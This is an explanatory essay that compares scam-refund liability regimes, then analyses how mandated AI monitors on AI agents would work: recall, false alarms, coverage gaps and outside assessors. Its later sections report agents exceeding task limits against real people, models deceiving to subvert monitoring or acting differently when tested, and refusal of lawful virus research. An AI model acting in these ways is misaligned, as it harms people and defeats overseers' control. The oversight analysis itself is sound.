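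Firms interrupted more payments they considered risky, such as transfers abroad, cryptocurrency purchases and payments by customers who seemed vulnerable. Total use of Faster Payments kept growing, so most customers apparently tolerated the checks, but it could have grown even if a small group of lawful customers had payments stopped repeatedly. Some people the evaluators interviewed also feared de-risking, in which a firm avoids refunds by dropping customers who are likely to need them.

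The evaluators found little sign that customers had become careless because they expected refunds, or had invented scams to claim money. Firms rejected about 3% of claims for lack of care, and claims rejected as fraudulent made up 0.5% of the value. Some firms suspected more fraud than they could prove. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed, so carelessness could still grow as more people learn of it.

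#### Why the regulator reports 88%

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) reports that victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost to these scams, between October 2024 and March 2026. Frontier Economics puts the share at 65% for the first year. The PSR counts only claims that firms have judged eligible for a refund, while Frontier Economics counts all confirmed scam losses.

Suppose customers report £1,000 in scam losses and their banks decide that £260 of it falls outside the rule. If the banks refund £650 of the remaining £740, the regulator's method gives a refund rate of 88% and the evaluators' method gives 65%.

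The regulator's figure measures only whether firms pay the claims they accept. It would not reveal a firm that wrongly rejected half its claims, because rejected claims are excluded. Firms accepted about 301,500 of the roughly 438,300 claims in those 18 months. One firm rejected over a quarter of claims for lack of care, while others rejected none on that ground. The share of losses refunded ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, although differences in record-keeping explain some of this variation.

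Both percentages cover only victims who seek a refund. About half do, so the share of losses that victims as a whole recover is lower than either percentage.

### The EU combines monitoring with liability

EU law has so far mostly treated monitoring and refunds separately. The current payment-security rules specify some of what monitoring must consider, including stolen login details, the payment amount, known fraud methods and signs of malicious software. Other provisions require banks to refund payments the customer did not authorise.

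These refund provisions are strict. *Payment services* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU on its judgment of 15 October, describes how a thief took about €700 from a Polish woman who had entered her banking details on a fake website. Her bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent. The Court held that the bank had to refund her by the end of the next business day and could then try to recover the money from her. It could have withheld the refund only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud and had told the authorities.

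If the brother lived in Dublin, those provisions would not help him, because he authorised the payment for the van himself. Customers bore €84 million of the €112.7 million in fraud losses that payment firms based in Ireland recorded in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation still requires payment firms to monitor transactions, but it also makes a firm that lacks adequate fraud prevention cover the customer's resulting loss. A firm that breaches this detection mandate may therefore have to pay the victim as well as a fine. Negotiators reached a deal in November 2025, and the Council of the EU circulated the final compromise text in April 2026.

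The regulation comes closer to the UK rule for one kind of scam. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) describes Article 59, which requires a bank to refund a consumer tricked by a fraudster who posed as that bank through its usual channels, for example with a faked caller number. The customer must tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay in full or explain why it refuses, and it can refuse only if it reasonably suspects that the customer committed fraud or was grossly negligent. Article 59 has no equivalent of the UK's £85,000 limit, but it would not cover the brother, because the fraudster posed as a seller.

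The regulation also extends some responsibility beyond banks. Telephone and internet companies must try to stop impersonation on their networks. An online platform that knows of fraudulent content and leaves it up can become liable to a bank that has refunded the victim. According to the recitals, a technology supplier that fails to support the required customer authentication should be liable for direct losses, up to the amount of the payment. In the UK, by contrast, banks pay for refunds and online platforms contribute nothing, although about 69% of scam cases, accounting for 30% of losses, begin on those platforms.

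None of this is law yet. The Council adopted the text on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Parliament's economic committee approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so banks are unlikely to face the new liability before the second half of 2028.

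#### Paying for every loss or only for failures

The British and European approaches give firms different reasons to improve. Suppose a new tool would cost a bank £1 million a year and prevent scams that would otherwise cost it £1.5 million in refunds. A British bank should buy the tool even if regulators don't know about it. A European bank, which pays only when its prevention was inadequate, saves nothing by buying it unless a court or supervisor would treat the tool as part of adequate prevention. It has more reason to copy other banks and keep good records, much as banks do to comply with money laundering rules.

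Under liability for failures, a firm that took every reasonable precaution doesn't pay for a scam it could not have stopped, and customers have more reason to be careful. But the victim or a regulator has to show what the firm should have done, which is hard when the firm holds most of the evidence.

#### Singapore and Australia

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in effect since December 2024, holds firms liable for their failures. It covers phishing, in which a fraudster obtains someone's login details and uses them to take money. The bank pays if it breached one of its listed duties. Otherwise, the telephone company pays if it breached one of its own. If neither did, the customer bears the loss. Since June 2025, the banks' duties have included monitoring for accounts being rapidly emptied. The framework excludes payments that the victim made himself, so it would not help the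 brother either.

Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. The law lets the government require banks, telephone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Firms that breach these duties face fines and may have to compensate victims, but refunds are not automatic. The duties apply to an industry only once the government designates it, and in late 2025 officials were still consulting on the designations and detailed codes.

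### When liability for outcomes fails

The brother knows that he lost £8,000, when he lost it and which bank sent it. Liability works less well when victims lack such information or have too little reason to claim. If a fraud takes £5 from each of 200,000 people, few victims will claim, although the total is £1 million. The UK's £100 deduction can reduce such claims to nothing. Unclaimed losses also give banks less reason to prevent fraud. If a bank expects only half of its defrauded customers to claim, the threshold for calling about an £8,000 payment rises from 0.5% to 1%.

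UK customers have 13 months to report a scam, but victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to do so. That average comes from 594 cases handled by Refundee, a firm that represents victims, and its clients may not be typical. Even so, the time limit probably excludes many people who lost large sums, and it gives banks less reason to look for the scams that take longest to discover.

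A harm can also exceed what the firm can pay. Suppose a firm with £10 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing £1 billion in damage. The expected damage is £10 million a year, but the firm can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is £100,000. It would refuse to spend £1 million a year to remove the risk, even though this would prevent ten times as much in expected damage. Compulsory insurance can help if insurers judge the risk correctly, but an insurer may then require particular software, so the tool would again be prescribed, by contract instead of regulation.

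Most scam refunds are small enough to avoid this problem. More than 99% of eligible UK claims fall below the £85,000 limit, and most firms in the evaluation could absorb the cost. At one firm, though, yearly refunds rose by an amount equal to 2.6% of its revenue, and a growing firm with thin profits may find that hard to sustain.

Money can also be a poor remedy. A person whose intimate pictures spread online may never learn which platforms hold copies, and compensation would not remove them. The case for requiring prevention is stronger for such harms, even though filters also delete lawful posts.

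A British bank pays when it misses a scam, but it usually owes nothing to an honest customer whose payment it delays. Regulators could require banks to pay customers a fixed amount, say £50, for each lawful transfer held for more than a day. Banks would then have a financial reason to check quickly and to avoid stopping the same harmless customer repeatedly.

Money laundering is the hardest case because the launderer wants the payment to go through and no victim files a claim. The people a drug gang harms can rarely trace that harm to a transfer. A government could charge the bank for each case of laundering that came to light, but the charge would also have to cover the cases nobody discovers. If a laundered payment does £100,000 of harm and the authorities find one case in 100, the charge would have to be £10 million. Nobody knows the discovery rate, so supervisors inspect the monitoring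 system instead.

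## What would follow if law required AI monitors on AI systems

The detection mandates described so far require firms to monitor people's payments, posts and messages. A future law could also require AI developers to monitor their own systems. Many of these systems are agents, which carry out a task through a long series of actions such as running code, opening files and sending messages. An AI monitor is another AI system that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks some of them.

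Suppose a company in Leeds asks an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent deletes 4,000 old test files. The company wanted those files gone, but a monitor may flag the deletions because sabotage can look the same. The alert would be a false positive, like the one on the nurse's transfer.

### What the law requires now

Four sets of rules for developers of the most capable AI models require plans, reports and, in one case, audits. None requires a developer to run an AI monitor.

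| Rules | Risk framework | Incident reports | Outside checks | AI monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, for the EU's AI Office | Yes | Independent evaluations, with exceptions | Listed as an example |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, published | Within 15 days | No compulsory audit | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, published | Within 72 hours | No compulsory audit | Not required |
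| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, published | Within 72 hours | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | Not required |

The EU's AI Act requires these developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A voluntary code describes one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the code's text, lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs or outputs as one of eight examples of safety measures. A developer could instead limit access to vetted users or train the model to refuse certain requests.

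The code is firmer about computer security. It calls for software that detects suspicious activity on all of a developer's networks and devices, and a team to respond to the alerts. A developer may still substitute another measure that achieves the same objective. It may also ignore the code and prove another way that it complies with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

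By contrast, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. They choose the methods themselves but must then follow their own framework. A developer that promises to monitor all its agents therefore breaks the law if it leaves some out, and so takes on more legal risk than one that makes only vague promises.

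The duty to report incidents gives developers little reason to search for them. In California, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, so a developer that never looks may have nothing to report. American banks, by contrast, must also report what they had "reason to suspect".

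Illinois follows the same model as California and New York but adds audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The auditor must assess whether a developer has substantially complied with the law and must examine the developer's internal controls (Cooley, 2026). An auditor could discover that a promised monitor doesn't exist, but the requirements Cooley lists don't set a minimum recall or maximum false-alarm rate for monitors.

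### Chatbots that must detect suicidal users

The nearest existing mandate covers companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* prohibits operators from offering one without a protocol for "detecting and addressing suicidal ideation". When the chatbot detects such thoughts or signs of self-harm, it must refer the user to a crisis service. Staff can't read every conversation as it happens, so in practice the law requires detection software, although that software monitors what the user writes rather than what the AI does.

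The New York law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Polk. California also requires operators to report to regulators and, according to Mondaq, to publish their detection protocol. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that by June 2026 twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, all of which require a crisis protocol. In Georgia and Washington the protocol must also cover self-harm related to eating disorders, and in Connecticut and Rhode Island it must cover threats to other people.

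Many false alarms are acceptable under these laws because the response is mild. Suppose users hold 10 million conversations a day, and in one out of 1,000 the user expresses suicidal thoughts. Software that catches 95% of those conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others would correctly refer 9,500 users to a hotline and needlessly refer 99,900. Only about 9% of the referrals would be correct, but a user who doesn't need the hotline can ignore the referral. If the law required operators to call the police instead, the same error rate would mean officers needlessly visiting almost 100,000 people a day.

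New York's penalty may also limit defensive flagging. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* lists the state's maximum fine as $15,000 a day for a violation and notes that operators don't have to report users to anyone. The statute requires "reasonable efforts", so an operator with a sound protocol should not owe a fine for every user it misses.

### How voluntary monitoring could become compulsory

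Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). His proposal is for human assessors and would not require a particular kind of monitoring software.

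The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, also states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". It offers to help develop best practice that could later inform formal technical standards.

Best practice can still become a duty without new legislation. According to the EU code's first recital, appropriate measures will often require a developer to adopt at least the state of the art. If all the leading developers run monitors, regulators may come to expect them, as they did with monitoring software at large American banks.

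Regulators could require AI monitors before anyone knows how to judge compliance. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are "poorly understood". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing AI safety is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control. A regulator that required a specific monitor now could lock in a weak one. But banks' experience suggests that regulators may have to wait a long time for good measures of success.

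### What developers already run

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes two kinds of safeguards for the AI agents the company uses internally. In asynchronous monitoring, software checks records of what agents have done. Blocking measures act earlier and include sandboxes that confine an agent to a closed computing environment, reviews of proposed code changes, and classifiers that can stop an action.

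A monitor that checks an agent's records resembles a bank's transaction monitoring, and a blocking classifier resembles a platform's upload filter. Checking records doesn't delay the agent's work, but it comes too late if the damage is irreversible.

A monitor can't flag actions it never receives. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists a case that Anthropic disclosed in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents that OpenAI runs internally on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. It estimated that OpenAI's monitoring system could check only about 75% to 94% of their traffic, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

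Gaps like these reduce the recall of the whole system. If a monitor covers 75% of all actions and catches 80% of the harmful ones among them, it catches 60% of all harmful actions, assuming they are equally common among unmonitored actions. OpenAI's coverage was far better than TD Bank's, although no law required OpenAI to monitor anything.

In August 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in a cybersecurity test had gone beyond the limits of their task and acted against real people. After this accident, it paused its riskiest tests and added real-time monitoring, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. Developers and testers evidently have reasons to monitor agents without a legal duty, since an accident can harm them too.

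#### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because its safeguards were strong. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

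This was a fairly light review. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not inspect the monitoring system. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither. The findings are a reason to be cautious about relying on developers' public descriptions of their monitors, but they don't include an error rate for Anthropic's system.

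### Fifty million actions a day

Suppose a developer's agents take 50 million actions a day, and one in a million is harmful. A monitor with a recall of 80% catches 40 of the 50 harmful actions. If its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 1,250 is correct. As with payments, precision is low because harmful cases are rare. If a person needs ten minutes to review each alert, one day's alerts take about 8,340 hours, a full day's work for more than 1,000 people.

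The developer could add a second monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and alert a person only when both monitors flag an action. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the second monitor will also flag 36 of the 40 correct alerts and 500 of the 50,000 false ones. About one alert in 15 is then correct, and a dozen people can review them all.

Independence means that the second monitor flags harmless actions at the same rate whether or not the first one flagged them. This is unlikely in practice, because the harmless actions that the first monitor flags are the ones that look most dangerous. Even a monitor from a different company would probably flag more than 1% of them.

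Shared training makes the problem worse. Two monitors may derive from the same model or learn from the same labelled examples. If nearly all the mass deletions in those examples were sabotage, both monitors may learn to treat mass deletion as a sign of sabotage and flag the clean-up in Leeds. They may also both overlook kinds of harm that were missing from the examples.

In the table, "shared errors" means that the second monitor flags 30% of the first one's false alarms and misses only harmful actions that the first one also misses.

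| When a person gets an alert | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first monitor flags the action | 40 | 10 | 50,000 |
| Both flag it, independent errors | 36 | 14 | 500 |
| Both flag it, shared errors | 40 | 10 | 15,000 |
| Either flags it, independent errors | 49 | 1 | 549,500 |
| Either flags it, shared errors | 45 | 5 | 535,000 |

A developer that simply multiplied the two monitors' error rates would be too optimistic, because the monitors share some errors. If it required both monitors to agree, it would get 30 times as many false alerts as it expected, although it would also catch four more harmful actions. If a flag from either monitor were enough, it would miss five harmful actions a day instead of one.

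A law that required two monitors would not solve this, because a developer could comply with two versions of the same model. Regulators could instead ask developers to measure how often the monitors make the same mistake. For example, a developer could run both monitors on 10 million recorded actions, nearly all harmless. The first would flag about 10,000 and the second about 100,000. If their errors were independent, both would flag about 100 of the same actions, but with the shared errors in the table, that number would be about 3,000.

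If several companies bought the same monitor, they could all miss the same harmful behaviour, like banks that share a vendor's settings.

### Overload and defensive flagging

The example suggests that overload would recur, but developers have more ways to reduce it than banks do. They can group alerts by task, so if the 50,000 false alerts came from 5,000 tasks, reviewers would open 5,000 cases. They can also have the monitor block a suspicious action and make the agent ask its user for permission. The company in Leeds would lose a few minutes confirming that it wanted the files deleted, whereas a frozen bank account could make the nurse miss her rent.

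When agents work inside the company that developed them, much of the harm from false alarms also falls on the developer, because its own projects stop. Developers therefore have a stronger reason than banks to make their monitors precise, but they also have a reason to switch off a monitor that interrupts too much work.

The amount of defensive flagging would depend on the penalty. Suppose a law imposed an expected fine of $100,000 for each harmful action that a developer failed to report, and software could file a report for one cent. Under the "crying wolf" formula, the developer would save money by reporting any action with more than a one in 10 million chance of being harmful. Even an action that the first monitor has not flagged has about a one in 5 million chance of being harmful, so the developer would report all 50 million actions every day, and the reports would be useless.

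Current American laws define incidents narrowly. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's law, two require death or bodily injury, one requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and one requires deception that materially increases such a risk. An ordinary alert about deleted files doesn't qualify. If lawmakers worry that developers will avoid looking for incidents, they could extend the reporting duty to incidents a developer had reason to suspect. That would encourage monitoring, but also some of the defensive reporting common among banks.

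### Learning from missed cases

A developer can keep a complete record of what its agents did, whereas a bank sees only part of a chain of payments. When the developer improves a monitor, it can run the new version on past records to find what the old one missed. It can also ask the agent's user whether a flagged action was intended, which a bank often can't do without warning a suspect.

Developers can also estimate a monitor's recall by planting test cases. If a developer adds 200 records of harmful actions to a monitor's normal workload and the monitor flags 160 of them, its recall on such cases is about 80%, with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points.

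The AI Security Institute used part of this method for a monitor that looked for cheating by AI models during tests. The institute says staff adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then estimated how much it missed by checking it against examples of cheating that people had found by hand. They still treated its results as a minimum, since it could have overlooked other cases.

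A broken monitor raises few alerts, so without regular tests, it can make a system look safer than it is. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. Because of the gap, the company revised its past assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk. If a gap means that some requests never reach the classifier, sending a harmless test request through each route every day should reveal it quickly.

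Planted cases measure recall only for the kinds of harm that someone thought to include, a weakness that banks would recognise. A monitor could catch all 200 and still miss a new kind of sabotage.

Testing the watched system is harder than testing the monitor. A developer can test a monitor by replaying old records as often as it likes, but a live agent may recognise that it is being tested or watched and behave differently. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. The problem may be growing, since the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Launderers also change their behaviour to avoid detection, but a developer, unlike a bank, trains what it monitors, and that training can make its systems easier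 or harder to monitor.

### Refusing risky users

A developer that must monitor outside customers faces the same calculation as a bank. Suppose a small university laboratory pays $3,000 a year to use a model in its research on viruses. Its questions trigger 200 alerts a year, which cost $10 each to review, and the risk of penalties for missing someone dangerous adds an expected $1,500 a year. The developer loses $500 a year on the laboratory. A drug company that asks the same questions but pays $300,000 a year is still a very profitable customer.

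The developer could close the laboratory's account or, unlike a bank, train the model to refuse most questions about viruses, whoever asks them. Training the model to refuse may be cheaper, and outsiders would find it harder to notice because regulators would have no account closures to count. Similarly, a companion chatbot's operator could make the chatbot avoid any conversation about death, even with a grieving user who is in no danger.

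The EU code addresses this problem in a recital that encourages developers to reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that this precision takes more technical effort. A mandate that punished only failures to catch misuse would give developers little reason to make that effort. Regulators could counter this by also measuring how often a system refuses lawful requests from, say, a panel of working scientists.

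Vetting customers would help the laboratory if it cost less than reviewing the alerts. One $500 check that eliminates 150 of the 200 alerts would save $1,500 in review costs and make the account profitable. If the developer instead refuses to serve the laboratory, the researchers may switch to a model they can download and run themselves, where the developer cannot see what they do.

### Who answers for a mistake

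Several parties could share the blame if a harmful action got past an AI monitor. The law might have required the monitor, a vendor might have built it, the developer might have chosen its threshold, and an employee might have dismissed its alert. The company that gave the agent its task might have given it too much access. As with bank analysts, the employee could easily take the blame for a system she had no power to change.

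California's law holds a developer to its own framework, so a developer that promised to review certain alerts within an hour and took a week can't blame the regulator. A law that prescribed a particular monitor would make it easier to shift the blame, because the developer could answer that it had run what the law required.

A developer that builds both the agent and the monitor can't blame a vendor for a failure. But because both systems come from the same company, and perhaps the same training data, they are more likely to share flaws. An independent monitor would reduce that risk but add another party to any dispute over who is responsible.

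Making developers liable for the harm their AI systems cause would leave the choice of monitor to them. This could work when a system deletes someone's files, because the victim knows what happened and the developer can usually afford to pay. It would work less well for a catastrophe that costs more than the developer owns.

### When a single miss can be a catastrophe

When a bank misses one laundered payment, the harm is usually limited, unless the payment funds a terrorist attack. California's AI law concerns much larger harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The possibility of such losses can justify far more false alarms than a bank should accept.

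In the example, reviewing a day's 50,000 alerts at $10 each costs about $500,000, or $12,500 for each of the 40 harmful actions caught. If a harmful action typically does $1,000 of damage, the monitor costs much more than it saves. But if one in 10,000 harmful actions would cause $1 billion of damage, the average is at least $100,000 per action, so catching 40 a day prevents an expected $4 million of damage.

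This argument justifies paying for reviews, but not raising alerts that nobody reads. A developer that could review only 5,000 of the day's alerts, picked at random, would find about four of the 40 harmful actions its monitor had caught. It would also need to act in time, because an alert the next morning is almost worthless if no one can reverse the action.

Developers could therefore vary the threshold according to what an action could do. Suppose 1% of the agents' actions, or 500,000 a day, are irreversible, such as sending a model's files outside the company. The developer could block suspicious actions in this group and accept a false-alarm rate of 1%, or 5,000 interruptions a day. It could set a higher threshold for flagging the other 49.5 million actions and check them afterwards. Anthropic's report already assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

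A mandate with one error rate for all actions would discourage this. Regulators could instead list the few kinds of action that a developer must be able to stop in time, and leave it more freedom over the rest. They would still have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and nobody has the data to do this well. If they overestimate the risk, almost any number of false alarms will seem worthwhile.

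### On-site assessors

Human assessors can check things that a monitor can't, including whether the monitor works. Amodei's proposal has already led to a trial. According to Akinai (2026), an editor at a Japanese news site, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic can't veto their risk analyses.

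Six people can't replace a monitor. If each read 50 alerts a day, they would cover 300 of the 50,000 in the example. But they can ask which agents the monitor leaves out, plant test cases without warning, and talk to employees who think a safeguard has failed. METR's estimate of how much agent traffic OpenAI could monitor came from a pilot exercise that gave outside researchers deep access, and a count of alerts would not have revealed it.

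Giving assessors access to information doesn't guarantee that the public will see it. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the study, the assessors could freely share their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative because it wanted to withhold details that could help competitors. This is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement.

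The amount of information companies withhold can vary. METR stated that the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, did not depend on further redacted information except where the report noted it.

SE Gyges rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, arguing that METR is too small, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. A bank can't send its examiners away, and the authorities behind them can impose penalties, as they did with TD Bank. The criticism shows that METR lacks a regulator's powers, but its work can still be useful, since it published the gap in OpenAI's monitoring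 without them.

Lawmakers could give assessors some of those powers without prescribing any software. Illinois will require auditors to be free of specified conflicts of interest. Under the EU code, a developer generally may not delay independent evaluators' findings about a released model by more than 30 business days. In Illinois, a developer must give the audit report to a state agency and the attorney general, but may publish a redacted version to protect trade secrets.
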